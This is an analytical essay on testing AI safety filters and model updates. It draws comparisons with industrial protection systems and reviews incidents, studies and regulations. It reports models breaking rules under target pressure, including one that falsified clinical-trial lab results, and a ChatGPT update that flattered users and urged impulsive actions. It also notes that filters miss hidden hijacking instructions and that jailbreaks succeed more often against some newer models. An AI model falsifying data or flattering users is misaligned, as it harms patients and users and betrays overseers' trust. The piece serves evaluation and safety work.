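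The biggest difference between filters and protection logic is that people search for a filter's gaps. An attacker tries one wording after another and may share the one that works, whereas a water level falls regardless of whether a wire is missing from the pump's start circuit. The zero-failure formula assumes random demands, so even 4,603 blocked prompts in a row would provide little evidence of how a filter would perform against an attacker who adapts. In this respect, partial testing is a more serious weakness for filters than for protection logic.

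On the other hand, developers usually accept some errors from a filter. One that misses 5% of harmful prompts may be useful if the model itself also refuses many of them, but that rate would be far too high for a SIL 4 protection function. Real error rates can be much higher. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft tested three openly available filters on 13 data sets. On average, the filters missed 46% to 59% of the items they should have flagged. Several of the data sets consist of instructions hidden in documents to hijack an AI system, which some filters may not be designed to catch.

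A filter is also quick to test. At ten prompts a second, 10,000 prompts take about 17 minutes, and the test doesn't require shutting down a plant or wear out any relays. Trials in live use are more informative for a filter than for a reactor, because real demands on a filter are common. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a service that handles a million prompts a day receives 1,000 harmful ones.

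Live traffic is hard to use for testing because it often lacks an oracle, a way to determine the correct result. Faulkner and colleagues point out that privacy rules often prevent staff from reading users' prompts, so a company can see what its filter decided but not whether the decision was right. They used a second model to estimate whether each decision was right. For the weakest filter, these estimates were correct in 84% of cases, compared with 58% for assuming the filter was always right. Where privacy rules also barred other models from reading the prompts, the researchers used a scrambled numerical representation of each prompt instead. The results then ranged from half a percentage point worse than trusting the filter to three points better.

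Developers can often restore an old filter within hours, while replacing software across a fleet of aircraft takes much longer. Restoring the filter quickly limits the harm from a bad update, but only after somebody notices the problem. It also does not take back dangerous instructions that a user has already copied. Similarly, when CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rules, this did not restart the computers that had already crashed.

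### Three updates that went wrong

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

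The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

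Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Checking that every section of the specification had a test would have exposed the missing sycophancy test, while running more of the same tests would not have helped.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models, which intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another inserted stray characters, such as Thai letters in an English answer.

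The third bug closely resembles the accelerometer fault on the Boeing 777. A compiler error could make the system miss the most likely next word. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for what looked like a narrower problem. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler error. Whether the error appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

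Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which is a form of masking. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. One bug lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to dates the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes from Anthropic's status page, and the ability to reverse an update quickly was of little use during that month.

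In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In its public apology, xAI blamed a change to the surrounding software, not the underlying model. The change had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok copied the extremist views of some users. The change was active for about 16 hours.

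| Incident | What changed | Did a safety filter change? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model's training | No |
| Anthropic, August and September 2025 | Servers, routing and compiled code | No |
| xAI, July 2025 | The model's instructions | No |

These incidents are good evidence that release tests can miss serious regressions in AI systems. But none of the companies blamed a filter, so the incidents support the comparison with filters only indirectly. The direct evidence comes from experiments like Shire and Kim's, and from the releases that Ming and colleagues documented at Sangfor.

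### Are newer versions safer?

Li and colleagues built 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify. One version of each scenario orders the agent to meet the target, and the other only makes the target attractive. The table shows how often models from nine families committed deliberate violations.

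| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Small Qwen, 3 to 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM, 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax, M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
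| Large Qwen, 3 to 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Violations rose in four families and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were larger than chance could easily explain. The average change across all nine was 1.3 points, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed both. Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect score, but with only 40 scenarios, that result is statistically compatible with failures in up to 8.8% of similar scenarios. Other AI models judged the violations, and no person checked their judgments.

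Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. They report that attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, by 8 and 10 points, and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models, by 7 and 5 points. These changes do not match the paper's success rates for individual models, which show a rise of 21 points from GPT-4o (about 5%) to GPT-5 (about 27%) and hardly any change for Qwen. Both sets of figures show GPT and Claude getting worse and Pixtral getting better, but the sizes of the changes are unreliable. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer prompts, which gave them more chances to produce something harmful.

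Al Hasan and Biswas found more stability between model generations. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and compliance with harmful ones stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models were similarly consistent. However, the comparison included few generations, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. It also used direct prompts, whereas Li and colleagues tested agents under pressure to meet a target, so a family that is stable on one kind of test may not be stable on the other.

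All these comparisons involve whole new models, which differ from their predecessors far more than a retrained filter usually does. They are a good reason to test every new version, but they can't show how often a routine filter update causes harm.

### Better release tests

A developer can keep one frozen set of prompts and collect a fresh one for each release. The frozen set shows whether old behavior has changed, but it becomes less representative as users find new attacks and developers train on its failures. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose testing with both sets after every update. They also suggest measuring drift, the share of requests on which two versions choose different outcomes. In the stalking example, at least 41 of the 1,000 verdicts changed, so drift would be at least 4.1% even though the total rose by only half a point. The proposal is conceptual and isn't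 supported by experiments. Developers would need to run both versions on the fresh prompts to tell whether a lower score comes from a worse filter or harder prompts.

Separate limits for each category would have blocked the stalking update. Chishti and colleagues recommend such limits. In their small trial, results on tasks that required structured output changed between model versions, while results on database and login code stayed stable. But they chose their limits by intuition, and results from small categories are noisy.

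Suppose a filter's true block rate is 95% in each of 20 categories, and the developer tests it on 50 new prompts from each. If every category must score at least 45 out of 50, an unchanged filter has a 54% chance of failing in at least one. Lowering the limit to 43 cuts this to 6%, but a category whose true rate has fallen to 85% would then pass about half the time. With 500 prompts per category and a limit of 90%, false alarms almost disappear, and a category that has fallen to 85% would pass only about once in 1,000 tests. Running those 10,000 prompts is easy, but collecting and labelling them is expensive.

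Counting negative flips reveals losses that are offset by gains, as in Sandoval and Topcu's retrained filters, even when the losses and gains fall within one category. The count does not show how serious each flip is. If verdicts vary between runs, the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change without an update. If 2% change, about 20 changes in 1,000 would be normal.

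In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure coverage inside a language model. They run about 100 harmful prompts through the model and find the 64 main directions in which its internal state varies. They then measure how many of these directions, and which combinations of them, a test set activates. The next table shows how much coverage rose on average when they added different prompts to one test set. The older measures count active neurons, whether or not those neurons relate to safety.

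| Prompts added | Rise in RACC coverage | Rise in older neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Other harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Reworded duplicates | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% |

A developer following the older measures would have thought that harmless prompts improved the safety tests most. Using RACC also improved test selection. When half of a mixed pool was selected with RACC, that half contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 with the older measures.

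These results come from tests of the built-in refusals of open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues did not test whether test sets with higher coverage find more regressions after an update. An update would also change the model's internal state, so coverage before and after it might not be comparable. Coverage was 25% lower when the test prompts came from different harm categories than the initial prompts. RACC could therefore undervalue tests of a new threat, which are often the ones a developer most needs.

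For a filter that reads a written policy, a more natural measure might be the share of the policy's rules that the tests exercise. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, did something similar for programs that AI models write from a description. They split the description into requirements and ask a language model whether a given test follows from the description. They then increase the model's attention to one requirement at a time, and count that requirement as covered if the model becomes more confident that the test follows.

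Tests designed to raise this coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults in two collections of programs, compared with 18% and 24% for tests designed to raise code coverage. The method can reveal a missing test even when the program lacks the corresponding code, which structural coverage can't do. The study didn't apply it to a filter's policy. If it worked there, it could have shown the pharmacy in the earlier example that no test covered its exception for printed doses.

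The strongest remedy so far is a mathematical guarantee. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight in a classifier. As long as every weight stays within its range, accuracy on the old task cannot fall below a stated level. If a weight is 2.0 and its safe range is 1.8 to 2.3, an update that would raise it to 2.6 has to stop at 2.3. The guarantee holds whatever data the developer uses for retraining.

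The researchers tried this on hate-speech classifiers, which they trained on one data set and then updated on five others. The updated classifiers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original data, though sometimes this made them slightly less accurate on the new data. But each classifier was a single layer on top of a frozen language model. The calculated limits become looser in deeper networks, and the guarantee would no longer apply if somebody replaced the frozen model, as in Shire and Kim's experiments.

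The guarantee also covers only average accuracy on prompts like those in the original sample, so it could hold even if the filter began missing most stalking requests. Developers could add a guarantee for each category, but this would leave the weights less room to change. To account for sampling error with 99% confidence, a developer using Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula has to subtract 4.8 percentage points from the guaranteed accuracy with 1,000 test items, or 1.5 with 10,000.

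### What the rules require after an AI update

Rules for AI updates are newer and less detailed than those for protection systems. They also differ in which changes they cover.

| Rules | Who they apply to | What triggers them | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA predetermined change control plans | Makers of AI-enabled medical devices who choose to submit a plan | A change described in the plan | Follow the approved steps for retraining, testing and release |
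| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring | A substantial modification | Repeat the conformity assessment |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign it | A change that materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Redo the risk assessment and update the model report before releasing the change |
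| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report |

The FDA's plans are closest to safety engineering practice. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before it sees the retrained model, so it can't lower them to fit a disappointing result. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that certified updates could provide evidence for these plans.

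Under a similar exception in the EU AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. An unplanned change counts as one only if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose, and the provider needs some kind of impact analysis to find that out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

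California's law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, so developers largely set that threshold themselves.

None of these rules sets a minimum number of tests, a limit for each category or a maximum number of negative flips. A developer who raises the threshold of a separate filter leaves the model itself unchanged, and might reasonably conclude that SB 53 does not require a new report, even if the filter now misses many more attacks. The EU code suits this case better because its criterion is whether the argument for acceptable risk still holds, and that argument may depend on the filter.

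SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised in its framework to test every filter update against separate limits for each category would have a legal reason to keep doing so.
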